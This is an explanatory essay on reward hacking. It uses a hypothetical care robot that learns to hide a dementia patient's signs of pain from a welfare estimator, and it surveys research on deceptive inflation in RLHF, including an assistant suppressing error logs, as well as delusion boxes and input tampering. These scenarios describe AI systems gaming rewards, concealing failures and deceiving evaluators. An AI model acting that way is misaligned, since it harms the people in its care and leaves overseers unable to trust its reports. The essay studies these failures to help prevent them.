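# Fooling a welfare estimator, and the problem of finding suffering in a learned model

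## Rewarding what a machine infers about a person

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and the training process adjusts the machine's behaviour so that later actions get more reward. In a game, the reward can be the score. Nobody can directly measure how another person feels, so the designers of a machine meant to make people better off have to use a substitute. They can reward outward signs of welfare, such as more smiling or less crying. Or they can build a second model, a welfare estimator, which estimates from those signs how the person is doing, and reward the machine when that estimate improves.

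*Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2020) describes a joke-telling robot that was rewarded when listeners laughed or smiled, and another whose reward came from a spoken verdict such as "very funny" after each joke. A third robot adjusted its distance, speed and eye contact to reduce two signals of discomfort, which were how much people shifted their bodies and how long they gazed at the robot. A chess companion for children instead used a reward based on the child's inferred mood. Its software estimated the probability that the child was in a positive mood from the child's smile and gaze and the state of the game. The reward was the change in that probability after the robot offered support.

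A robot that misjudges a joke does little harm, but the same choice of reward matters more when the person is ill and cannot easily correct the machine.

### A care robot and a resident who may be in pain

Suppose a robot looks after a nursing home resident who has dementia and a bad hip. She may be in pain, and when she is, she usually grimaces and complains. The robot can fetch a nurse, rearrange her pillows, talk to her, play music or leave the room.

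The situation is common. *Observing and treating pain in people living with dementia* (Kruijer, Achterberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the people with dementia in long-term care are regularly in pain, and many cannot put it into words. Their pain may show as agitation, aggression or low mood, and staff have to read it from faces, voices and changes in behaviour. The robot is also plausible. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) proposes that assistive robots in nursing homes should recognise "reluctant complaints" and distress, and hand control to a human when a resident needs compassion.

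A chain of causes links the resident to the robot's training. It starts with her latent state, a condition that others cannot observe and must infer, which here is how much she is suffering. This state produces outward signs. A camera and a microphone record some of them, staff type others into the care notes, and these records are the observations. The welfare estimator turns the observations into a numerical estimate of her suffering. A line of code turns that number into reward, with a lower estimate earning more. Training then adjusts the policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, towards whatever has earned reward so far. The robot acts under the adjusted policy, and the chain starts again.

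Those actions can reach every part of the chain, as the table sets out.

| Link | In the example | What the robot's actions can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| State | How much the resident is suffering | Relieve it by fetching a nurse with pain medicine, or worsen it by rough handling |
| Outward signs | Grimacing, groaning, complaints | Distract her, make her drowsy, or ignore her complaints until she gives up making them |
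| Observations | Video, sound, care notes | Block the camera, talk over her, or leave things out of the notes |
| Estimator | A model that scores her suffering | Bring about scenes on which the model makes mistakes |
| Reward | A number that rises as the score falls | Overwrite the number, if the robot has access to the computer that stores it |
| Policy | The robot's rule for choosing actions | Decide which situations the robot meets, and so what later training draws on |

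Only a change in her state helps the resident. Many of the other ways to raise the estimate are input tampering, which means changing how the observations relate to the state so that the estimate rises but the state does not improve. Input tampering does not require a plan. Training reinforces behavior that was followed by high reward, so tampering can start when an arm happens to be in front of the camera while the reward is high.

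The mathematics of reinforcement learning makes one of these routes more likely than it may seem. Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which Akalin and Loutfi define as the sum of all later rewards, each discounted according to its distance:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ close to 1, an action today earns credit for its effects next week. If the reward is for fewer complaints, ignoring a resident can earn credit because a resident who gets no response gradually stops complaining.

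In the simplest version of this mathematics, the machine observes the whole state of its surroundings before each action. The care robot, however, can only infer the most important fact in the room, how much the resident is suffering, from the signs she shows. Researchers call this partial observation. It affects both the robot's choice of actions and the reward, since the estimator also has to work from observations.

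### Fewer complaints, or lower inferred suffering

A robot rewarded for fewer complaints can earn that reward by fetching pain relief, but also by staying away from residents who complain or by keeping them half asleep. It earns nothing for helping a resident who suffers without complaining.

A reward for lower inferred suffering looks safer than a reward for fewer complaints, because an estimator can weigh one piece of evidence against another. If the resident falls silent but lies rigid, sleeps badly and flinches when someone moves her leg, a good estimator still returns a high suffering score. If the care notes show that she has just had a sedative, it can discount her quietness. The robot therefore gains little by suppressing a single sign, and a resident who never complains still counts. The reward is also defined in terms of suffering, which is what the designers care about.

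How much protection this gives depends on the estimator, and some are quite close to a count of signs. One is PainChek, an app that nursing homes already use as an aid to staff, not as a source of reward. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* describes how the app scans a person's face for three seconds and automatically measures nine facial features of pain. A member of staff then scores signs in the voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. There are 42 possible signs, and each adds one point. *Pain in people with dementia* (Hoti, Vahia and colleagues, 2026), by a team whose affiliations include the app's maker, analysed 2,125,022 of these assessments, covering 89,230 residents. A score of 0 to 6 means no pain, and 16 or more means severe pain. A robot rewarded for lowering this score could move a resident who scored 16 from "severe"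 to "none" by making ten signs disappear, whether or not the pain eased.

A more sophisticated estimator would do more than add up signs, but it would still learn from past cases how signs and suffering go together. That may not be enough, because observing a value is different from setting it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate this distinction from the study of causation with a lawn sprinkler. Someone who observes how long a sprinkler has been running learns something about the season, because the season influences how long people leave it on, but someone who sets the running time learns nothing about the season from it. Their notation distinguishes conditioning on an observed value d from do(d), which means setting the value from outside.

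The resident's face works like the sprinkler. In ordinary footage, a relaxed face is evidence of comfort because her state influences her face. Once the robot has smoothed her face by some means other than making her comfortable, her state no longer determines what the camera records. The probability that she is suffering is then the same as it was before anyone looked at her. An estimator that treats the calm face as an ordinary observation will score her suffering too low.

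### Reward hacking

Researchers call the general problem reward hacking. Training uses a proxy for the true reward, which would express what people want. Designers assume that raising a good proxy should also raise the true reward, a premise that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states for language models.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this premise can fail. Write J(π) for the return that a policy π can expect. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

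J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. In their example, a household robot's owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the owner rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic, the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, so the two rewards are hackable. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal. An incomplete reward can therefore be harmless when there are few enough policies to choose from, but it rarely is when there are many. They prove that when the policies include every one that chooses among actions with some probability, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies alike or one of them ranks no policy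 above another.

This standard is strict, as they acknowledge, because it is not met if any harmful change of policy exists, even one that training may never find. Training does sometimes find one. They cite a robot that was learning to grasp an object and ended up between the object and the camera, which tricked the model that supplied its reward. They also point to experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept climbing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar divergence in language models whose reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, and adds that it worsens as the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data. A care robot would be prone to such drift. If its estimator was trained on footage of residents with human nurses,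 the robot's own habits will soon create scenes that the footage never contained.

### What the estimate is supposed to be of

So far "suffering" has stood for whatever the designers are trying to reduce. The word needs some care, because several nearby things are easier to measure. Cowden, Seidman and colleagues (2022), in *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults*, describe suffering as an undesired experiential state of considerable duration or intensity, which involves the loss of something the person perceives as good. Bueno-Gómez (2017), in *Conceptualizing suffering and pain*, proposes an unpleasant or even anguishing experience that severely affects a person both psychophysically and existentially. On either account it is something that a person undergoes, and four other things differ from it:

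- Tissue damage is a condition of the body, and pain can occur without it, as when an amputee feels pain in the missing limb.
- Distress behaviour, such as grimacing or crying out, is what other people can see and hear, and a person may suffer without showing it or show it for some other reason.
- Self-report is what the person tells others about the experience, and it depends on memory, language and a willingness to speak, which dementia can take away.
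- Momentary mood is how the person feels just now, and it can lift for the length of a song while the suffering goes on.

Pain is also not quite the same as suffering. Cowden and colleagues cite a study of emergency patients in which nearly one fifth of those who reported a high level of pain said they were not suffering.

A related dispute concerned the definition of pain. Since 1979, the International Association for the Study of Pain had defined it partly by how people describe it, and critics objected that this neglected infants and others who cannot speak. During the revision, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues wrote to the association's task force. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) recounts their argument that the old wording confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell that someone is in pain. The revised definition drops the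 reference to description, and its notes add that being unable to communicate does not rule out pain. A welfare estimator is a way to tell whether someone is in pain, and its designers may still be wrong about what being in pain is.

### A fooled estimator and a wrong target

A reward for inferred suffering can therefore fail in two ways, and the care robot can illustrate both.

Suppose first that the designers have built an estimator whose score closely follows the resident's suffering on ordinary footage. One day the robot leans in from the left to straighten her pillow, and its arm hides half of her face. The score drops and the reward rises, so training makes the robot slightly more likely to lean in this way. Some weeks later it does so on every visit, though her hip hurts as much as before. The estimator is designed to measure the right state, but the robot's position fools it by hiding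 the evidence.

Now suppose that nothing blocks the camera and the estimator makes no errors, but it measures only visible distress while the robot is in the room. Training leads the robot to play songs from the resident's youth, and she stops grimacing and hums along. Her visible distress has gone, and the score correctly reflects this, but at night she lies awake, frightened and in pain. The robot has not fooled the estimator, which accurately measured a correlate of suffering, something that usually accompanies suffering but can occur without it or be absent when it is present.

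A measure of what someone feels can be wrong even when no robot is optimising it and no one has tampered with it. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), software classified the facial expressions of older people as they answered questions from a robot or a human. When the researchers reviewed the video, they found that people labelled "Sad" or "Disgust" were often concentrating on a question or thinking of an answer. If a designer penalised the robot for those labels, it would learn to stop asking residents questions that required thought.

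The choice of target can also determine whether a robot appears to help. *The Effect of Using PARO for People Living With Dementia* (Pu, Moyle and colleagues, 2020) reports a small pilot trial with 43 residents who had dementia and chronic pain. Some of them had regular half-hour sessions with a robotic seal for six weeks. Researchers who watched for pain behaviour before and after each session recorded significantly less of it than under usual care. Care staff rated pain at the start and end of the six weeks, and their ratings showed no significant difference. Both results may be correct, since they cover different stretches of time. But a training process would have rewarded the seal if it used the researchers' scores, and given it little reward if it used the staff's ratings.

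The two failures need different repairs. A second camera on the other side of the bed would correct the estimator that the robot's arm had fooled. For the resident who hums by day and lies awake at night, it would only measure her visible distress more exactly. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask how the estimator would score the resident if it had full and undisturbed evidence about her. Tampering caused the error if the score would then rise to match her suffering, but if it would stay low, the estimator was tracking something else.

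In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an estimator has learned to model suffering or grimacing. If the two always occurred together in its training footage, both models would fit the footage equally well, and the designers could not tell from the estimator's accuracy which model they had built.

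## Fooling the estimate through its inputs

Training may favour a trick such as the arm in front of the camera over real help, depending on what the estimator takes into account. A small calculation shows how.

Suppose the resident has an even chance of suffering this evening. If she is suffering, she grimaces with probability 0.8 and complains with probability 0.7. If she is not, she does each with probability 0.1. Given her state, the two signs are independent. The robot can choose treatment or suppression. Treatment means fetching a nurse with pain relief, which lowers the chance of suffering to 0.2. Suppression means standing in the camera's line of sight and talking over her, which hides both signs but leaves the chance of suffering at 0.5.

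### An estimator that ignores the robot's action

Write S for "she is suffering" and o for what the estimator receives. Bayes' rule turns the chance of suffering before the evidence, P(S), into a chance after it, called the posterior:

P(S | o) = P(o | S) P(S) / [P(o | S) P(S) + P(o | not S) P(not S)]

An estimator that ignores the robot's action always uses 0.5 for P(S). Suppose it receives neither sign. A suffering resident would show neither with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and a comfortable one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The estimate is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.81), or about 0.07. The table gives all four cases and the share of treated evenings on which each occurs.

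| Signs received | Probability if suffering | Probability if not | Estimate | Share of treated evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimace and complaint | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Grimace only | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Complaint only | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

The average estimate after treatment is 0.31, weighting each estimate by its share. Suppression always produces the estimate in the bottom row, 0.07. A lower estimate gets more reward, so training strongly favours suppression.

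If the robot does nothing, the estimate averages 0.50, so treatment earns more reward than inaction. A robot that never discovered suppression would learn to fetch the nurse, and its designers might conclude from its record that the reward was sound.

### An estimator that takes the action into account

Suppose the estimator now has a correct model of both actions and a record of which one the robot took. After treatment, it starts from 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the four estimates become 0.93, 0.40, 0.28 and 0.02, with a weighted average of 0.20. After suppression, silence is certain whether or not she is suffering, so it carries no information. The estimate stays at 0.50, and treatment now scores better than suppression.

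The estimator does not need a perfect model for this. Suppose suppression in fact always works, but the estimator gives it only a probability q of working and assumes that otherwise the signs appear as usual. When it then receives neither sign, its estimate is

(0.06 + 0.94q) / (0.87 + 1.13q).

This exceeds treatment's 0.20 once q is above about 0.16. An estimator that gives the trick a one-in-five chance of working is wrong, but it still rewards the right action. The threshold for q rises as treatment becomes less effective. If treatment lowered the chance of suffering only to 0.4, q would have to exceed 0.59. The estimator is therefore most vulnerable to tampering when a condition is hard to treat.

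### Why a correct estimate cannot be gamed on average

The 0.20 and the 0.50 are exactly the chances of suffering that the two actions leave behind. This holds in general. For any action a,

Σₒ P(o | a) P(S | o, a) = P(S | a).

Each term on the left is the probability that she is suffering and that the estimator receives o. Summing over every o it could receive gives the probability that she is suffering. So if the reward falls linearly as the posterior rises, its expected value depends only on P(S | a), and the robot can raise it only by making suffering less likely. Hiding evidence changes the spread of the estimates but not their average. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which studies how one party can influence another's decision by choosing what evidence to produce, relies on the same fact, that Bayes' law fixes the expected posterior and doesn't otherwise constrain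 the distribution of posteriors.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, reach a matching result for a person working with an AI assistant. They show that if she knows the assistant's policy, she can still form calibrated beliefs when it interferes with what she observes, though she becomes less certain. They call one signal less informative than another if someone could generate it from the other without knowing the state. A suppressed record is less informative in this sense, since anyone can turn a record of grimaces and complaints into a blank one.

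The rule needs a correct model, a known action and a reward linear in belief. Each can fail.

Suppression lowers the average estimate only when the estimator's model understates how well suppression works. If suppression worked with probability q and the estimator used the same q, the average estimate after suppression would be 0.50 for any q. Designers can correct the model for tricks they have thought of, but when training produces a new one, the estimator treats the resulting silence as ordinary silence, and the average falls back towards 0.07.

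**An unseen action.** Suppose the estimator models both actions correctly and knows that the robot treats on half of all evenings and suppresses on the other half, but has no record of which action it took on a given evening. Silence then gives an estimate of 0.31. A treated resident still shows some sign on about a third of evenings, which raises the average estimate after treatment to 0.39. The overall average of 0.35 is correct, but suppression earns more reward on average than treatment, so training shifts the robot towards suppression. If the designers keep refitting the estimator to the robot's changing habits, the estimate for silence rises to 0.50, but the average for treatment rises to 0.52. Eventually the robot always suppresses, and the estimator correctly estimates the chance of suffering at 0.50. One attraction of belief-based reward, which is computed from the robot's own belief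 state, is that the robot has a record of its own actions.

Designers may prefer a reward that is not linear in the estimate. They might reward the robot whenever the estimate stays below an alarm level, or by bands like those that run from "none" to "severe" in PainChek. With the fully correct estimator and an alarm at 0.6, treatment sets off the alarm on the 12% of evenings when the resident both grimaces and complains. Suppression never does, because the estimate is 0.50 every time. Suppression therefore earns more reward, although nothing has deceived the estimator. With the alarm at 0.3, treatment earns more, because the estimate stays below the alarm on 76% of evenings with treatment and never with suppression.

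A smooth penalty curve can also favor suppression. If the penalty is the square of the estimate, high estimates count disproportionately. The average penalty is then 0.41 for doing nothing and 0.25 for suppression, though the resident is equally likely to suffer in both cases. Treatment still has the lowest average penalty, 0.13, but a robot that cannot treat her has a reason to hide her.

The standard example of this is Kamenica and Gentzkow's, in which a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and a prosecutor wants a conviction either way. Both put the chance of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor can commission an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, and half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge knows how the investigation works and updates correctly,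 but still convicts twice as many people as are guilty. The prosecutor gains because the verdict switches at a threshold instead of changing in proportion to the judge's belief.

### A person as the estimator

Many AI systems get their reward from human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the system's attempts at a task, and training fits a reward to their choices. These people are estimators, and they usually see only part of what happened.

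Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Each attempt has a true return, G. The evaluator sees only observations, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to choose the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief. If the training procedure assumes that she saw everything, it learns G_obs, the return each attempt appears to her to have. Training then maximises the policy's average apparent return, J_obs, rather than its average true return, J.

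The gap between appearance and truth has two parts. Overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which an attempt looks better than it is, and underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which it looks worse. Lang and colleagues define two failures, each by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better and has a higher average E⁺.
- Overjustification: the policy is truly worse and has a lower average E⁻. It pays a real cost to correct a bad impression.

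They prove that if the observations follow deterministically from the state, and the learned policy, which looks best, is neither truly best nor the truly best of those that look best, then it must show at least one of these failures. For any policy, average E⁺ minus average E⁻ equals J_obs minus J. The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound, under which a worse policy can look best only if evaluation error favours it by at least its shortfall in true return.

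Their main example is a software assistant that installs a graphics driver and then a second package, CUDA. The evaluator reads a log. The driver alone is worth 1, both together 11, and a failed attempt at CUDA brings the total down to −4. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log, and a failure hidden in this way costs a further r. If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant stopped there or failed and hid it. Let p be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. She then values that log at 1 − p(5 + r), and hiding looks better than an open failure whenever

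p < 5 / (5 + r).

If r = 5, the threshold is one half. An evaluator who thinks there is a 40% chance of a hidden failure behind a silent log values that log at −3. An open failure is valued at −4, so training favours deceptive inflation, in which the policy hides failures, even though a hidden failure is really worth −9.

Making evaluators more suspicious can cause a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds less than one time in three, so the assistant should stop after the driver. An evaluator who thinks there is a 60% chance that a silent log hides a failure values that log at −5, lower than an open failure. The assistant then learns in training to attempt the installation with full logging, even though it will probably fail, because stopping would look like a cover-up. A care robot whose evaluators distrusted every quiet room might learn to wake a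 comfortable resident so that the camera could record her saying she was well.

Lang and colleagues also show that more careful judging cannot always fix the problem. In one example, there are three actions, two of which usually lead to outcomes that look alike to the evaluator. The better of those two occasionally produces the third action's outcome, which looks different. If the evaluator favours the shared appearance, training picks the worse of the two because it produces that appearance more reliably. If she favours the other appearance, training picks the third action. No pattern of choices by the evaluator leads training to the best action.

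In one reassuring result, which corresponds to the expected-posterior rule, J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. She could then give correct feedback without looking at anything, by working out what the policy would achieve. Lang and colleagues regard these conditions as unrealistic, and anyone who could meet them would have little need to train on feedback.

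The incentive for this kind of deception is less contested than the evidence that training produces it in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training made language models better at convincing people but not more often right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that in the question-answering task, the reward model never saw the story the questions were about. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in simulation. They did not repeat the tests with people, and accept that the incentive to mislead exists.

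### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the problem comes from treating a person's judgement of appearances as a judgement of facts, one remedy is to model what she believed the facts were. For example, the evaluators of the grasping robot approved because they believed it was holding the object. A training procedure that accounted for this belief could treat their approval as approval of grasping rather than of what the robot had actually done.

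Lang and colleagues tried this in their software examples, using simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. In three of four settings, a procedure that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best policy where the ordinary procedure had failed. In the fourth, it still produced a policy that hid errors. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the procedure could not infer from the feedback how the evaluator valued each case separately. A reward function that strongly favoured suppression fitted the evaluator's choices as well as the true one did.

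No one could write down a nurse's beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a room. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore suppose that people judge by a limited set of features. For a care robot these might be pain, fear, sedation and company. Each course of events has true feature strengths, the evaluator has believed strengths, and she values each feature by a fixed weight. Her rating of an observation is then

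rating = Σ (believed strength of feature × weight of feature).

If the designers know the believed strengths, they can solve these equations for the weights and apply the weights to the true strengths. This works if every combination of features that can really occur can be built by scaling and adding combinations she believes she has seen. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, and more feedback on the same observations cannot remove it.

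They illustrate the danger with computer code. An evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Her ratings then carry no information about how she values security flaws, so a reward function that favours such flaws fits her feedback perfectly. If she also rates a piece of code whose flaw she does recognise, her ratings show how she values them. Her mistake about the earlier piece does no harm, provided the designers know she made it.

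For the care robot, this suggests showing evaluators some cases in which they can tell that a quiet resident has been sedated and is still in pain. Their ratings would reveal what they think of that outcome. But designers would still need the true feature strengths to reward the robot correctly, and they cannot observe the strength of the resident's pain. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might stand in for the human features, though this proposal is preliminary and they offer no experiments. Designers would then have to find suffering in a learned model's ontology instead of modelling the evaluator.

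Designers also can't solve this problem by forbidding a system to reduce what people observe. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes do so. In one of their examples, a user must choose between two settings of a command, and the assistant can show either the full manual or a summary that identifies the better setting but leaves out how much better it is. For a user who makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value, the summary leads to a slightly higher average payoff, about 3.93 against 3.86. Similarly, a robot that sent a nurse every second of video would hide nothing, but the nurse might miss an important grimace.

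### When more sensors help

Another remedy is to collect evidence that the robot cannot easily influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *RLHS*, using shopping chatbots and 200 people. They trained one model on ratings that language-model evaluators gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings the evaluators gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. The human participants then chatted with one of the two models, decided whether to buy, and rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

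A chatbot can change what a customer expects of a television but not the screen's resolution. People who used the model trained on immediate ratings gave it 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 once they knew the outcome. The other model's ratings were 3.69 and 3.71. On a measure of how well the purchases served the buyers, the first model scored −0.16 and the second 0.43.

For the resident, comparable evidence might be how she sleeps when the robot is elsewhere, or how she walks the next morning. This evidence is weaker than a product's specification, because we never learn for certain whether she was suffering. It also has to outweigh the absence of the signs that the robot has suppressed. Suppose designers add more signs, each of which independently appears with probability 0.7 if she is suffering and 0.1 if she is not. The table shows the average estimate when the estimator ignores the robot's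 action.

| Added signs | After treatment | After suppressing only the grimace and complaint | After suppressing every sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.003 |

If the robot can suppress only facial and vocal signs, adding other signs helps, but slowly. With two added signs, suppression still scores slightly higher than treatment, and treatment scores higher only with three. This is because an estimator that ignores the robot's action still counts the missing grimace and complaint as evidence of comfort, which the added signs have to outweigh.

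The last column shows what happens when a single action suppresses every sign of suffering. A sedative that dulled the resident's movements more than her pain would relax her face, quiet her voice, still her legs and smooth the trace from a sensor under her mattress. All of these signs depend on her being able to react. The estimator multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent, so each added sensor lowers its estimate of the chance that she is suffering. With five signs suppressed, that estimate is 0.3%, when the true chance is 50%.

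Designers can look for these shared weak points by asking what would make each new sensor fail along with the existing ones. A sedative that fools one camera would also fool a second, but a blood test would detect the sedative.

Extra sensors do little by themselves. If an estimator registers the robot's action and assigns some probability to it silencing every sign at once, that probability must exceed about 16% for treatment to score higher, whether there are two signs or five.

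## Rewarding the agent's own belief about the person's state

A robot that plans ahead already has something close to an estimator, in addition to a record of its own actions. To predict what will happen next, it maintains a belief state, an internal summary of what its past observations and actions imply about the present. Designers could therefore drop the separate estimator and compute the reward from the robot's own belief about how the resident is doing. This idea goes back to 2012, when it was proposed in response to a thought experiment from the year before.

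### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an ideal learner would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. Between the agent and the world they placed a "delusion box", a program d that the agent writes as part of each action. The world sends out an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ).

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. They compared four agents with unlimited computing power, which differ in what they maximise.

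| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by observations, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
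| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds its observations rule out | Not consistently, because invented observations rule out too little |

Let p be the first agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it could earn honestly, out of a maximum of 1. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), so the agent uses the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work earns 0.8, that threshold is about 0.83, and exploration can raise p past it.

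This agent needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up accurate information about the world. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI. But it would make a poor carer, because it could learn as much by provoking an unusual reaction in a resident as by relieving her pain.

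### Utility defined on an inferred world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) wanted a remedy that would work for agents with other aims. He proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then compute utility from the states in that model.

He gives his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. That judgement is about the dogs in his mental model, although he built the model from observations. If he watches a film, his observations change completely, but his beliefs about the dogs don't, because he knows the film is make-believe.

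In symbols, let h be the history of observations and actions, q the model that best explains it, and z a possible history of the hidden states in that model. The utility of h is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

If the only hidden state is whether the resident is suffering, and utility is 0 when she is suffering and 1 otherwise, then u(h) is one minus the posterior probability that she is suffering. Because the agent learns q from both its actions and its observations, q can include the effects of a delusion box.

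Hibbard worked through two examples. The first has three hidden on/off variables, s, r and v. At each step r takes the old value of s, and v takes the old value of r. The new s is on if exactly one of the old r and v was on, but there is a 1% chance that it takes the opposite value. The agent observes s and v but not r, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches r. It can also overwrite both observations with values of its choice.

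During a training period, the agent can discover that its observations and the world are different things. If it leaves its observations alone, they usually run through a cycle of seven steps. The two on/off variables it observes have only four combinations, so the position in the cycle must depend on something unobserved. If the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually reappears at the point it would have reached anyway. The simplest model that fits has three hidden variables, which overwriting does not affect. According to this model, overwriting cannot change r and only makes r harder to guess, since the cycle has a 1% chance of jumping at each unobserved step. The agent therefore leaves the box alone.

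In the second example, the agent has to predict a variable it can observe directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random value. An agent that keeps watching predicts correctly three times in four and guesses the rest, so it scores 0.875 on average. An agent that overwrites its observations averages 0.5.

Both examples reward the agent for guessing correctly, which gives it a reason to keep watching. A reward for low suffering gives it a weaker reason. If the robot's belief is correct, hiding evidence doesn't change its estimate on average, so it gains nothing by hiding it. But it also loses nothing unless it would have acted on the evidence.

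In the earlier example, the resident has an even chance of suffering, and treatment lowers this to 0.2. Suppose each call to the nurse also carries a penalty equal to a 0.1 chance of suffering. A robot that cannot see or hear the resident does best to call every evening, which gives a total of 0.30 for the chance of suffering plus the penalty. A robot that watches and listens first, and calls only if it notices a grimace or a complaint, lowers the total to 0.27, so losing its senses would raise the total by 0.03. If calling carried no penalty, the best policy would be to call every evening whatever the robot observed, and it would have no reason to keep its camera clear. Hibbard makes a related point about deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe.

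He also considered whether an agent might rewrite its utility function to reward delusion. He proved that it would not, as long as the agent changes itself only for a strict gain and the environment cannot read or alter its program. The agent would judge any rewrite by its current utility function, which does not reward delusion.

The proposal has two larger weaknesses. First, the model has to be accurate. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Second, as he points out in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the model depends on the agent's entire history, so the utility function must too. A robot that discovers today that a sleeping pill has been masking a resident's pain would have to revise its estimate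 for last week.

The other weakness is that designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can only write a specification, such as a description or a set of images, and hope that something in the finished model matches it. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching exist, and he acknowledges that a specification may match nothing or several things. In his first example, the specification "the environment variable that is not observed" matched exactly one variable.

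### How a tampered observation earns reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues looked beyond individual examples for general conditions under which an agent has no incentive to tamper. They drew the agent's situation as a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward, and even then it may not have one.

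They describe what the reward function receives as

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ).

Sₜ is the state at time t, and Θᴼₜ describes how the state produces the observation. For the care robot, Θᴼₜ would cover where the camera points and what is in front of it. Θᴼₜ normally varies to some extent, as when the robot turns its head. Input tampering means pushing Θᴼₜ outside its intended range.

The definition concerns the features of the state that matter for the task. If the robot tapes a photograph of a calm face over the lens, the camera still records whatever is in front of it, but its picture no longer depends on the resident. An action can now raise the reward along two paths:

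- A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, in which the robot relieves her pain and the observation reflects this
- A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, in which the robot changes how the observation comes about

Both paths reach the reward through the same observation, so a reward function that receives only the latest observation cannot tell them apart.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. On one square, it picks up a fake diamond that covers part of its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

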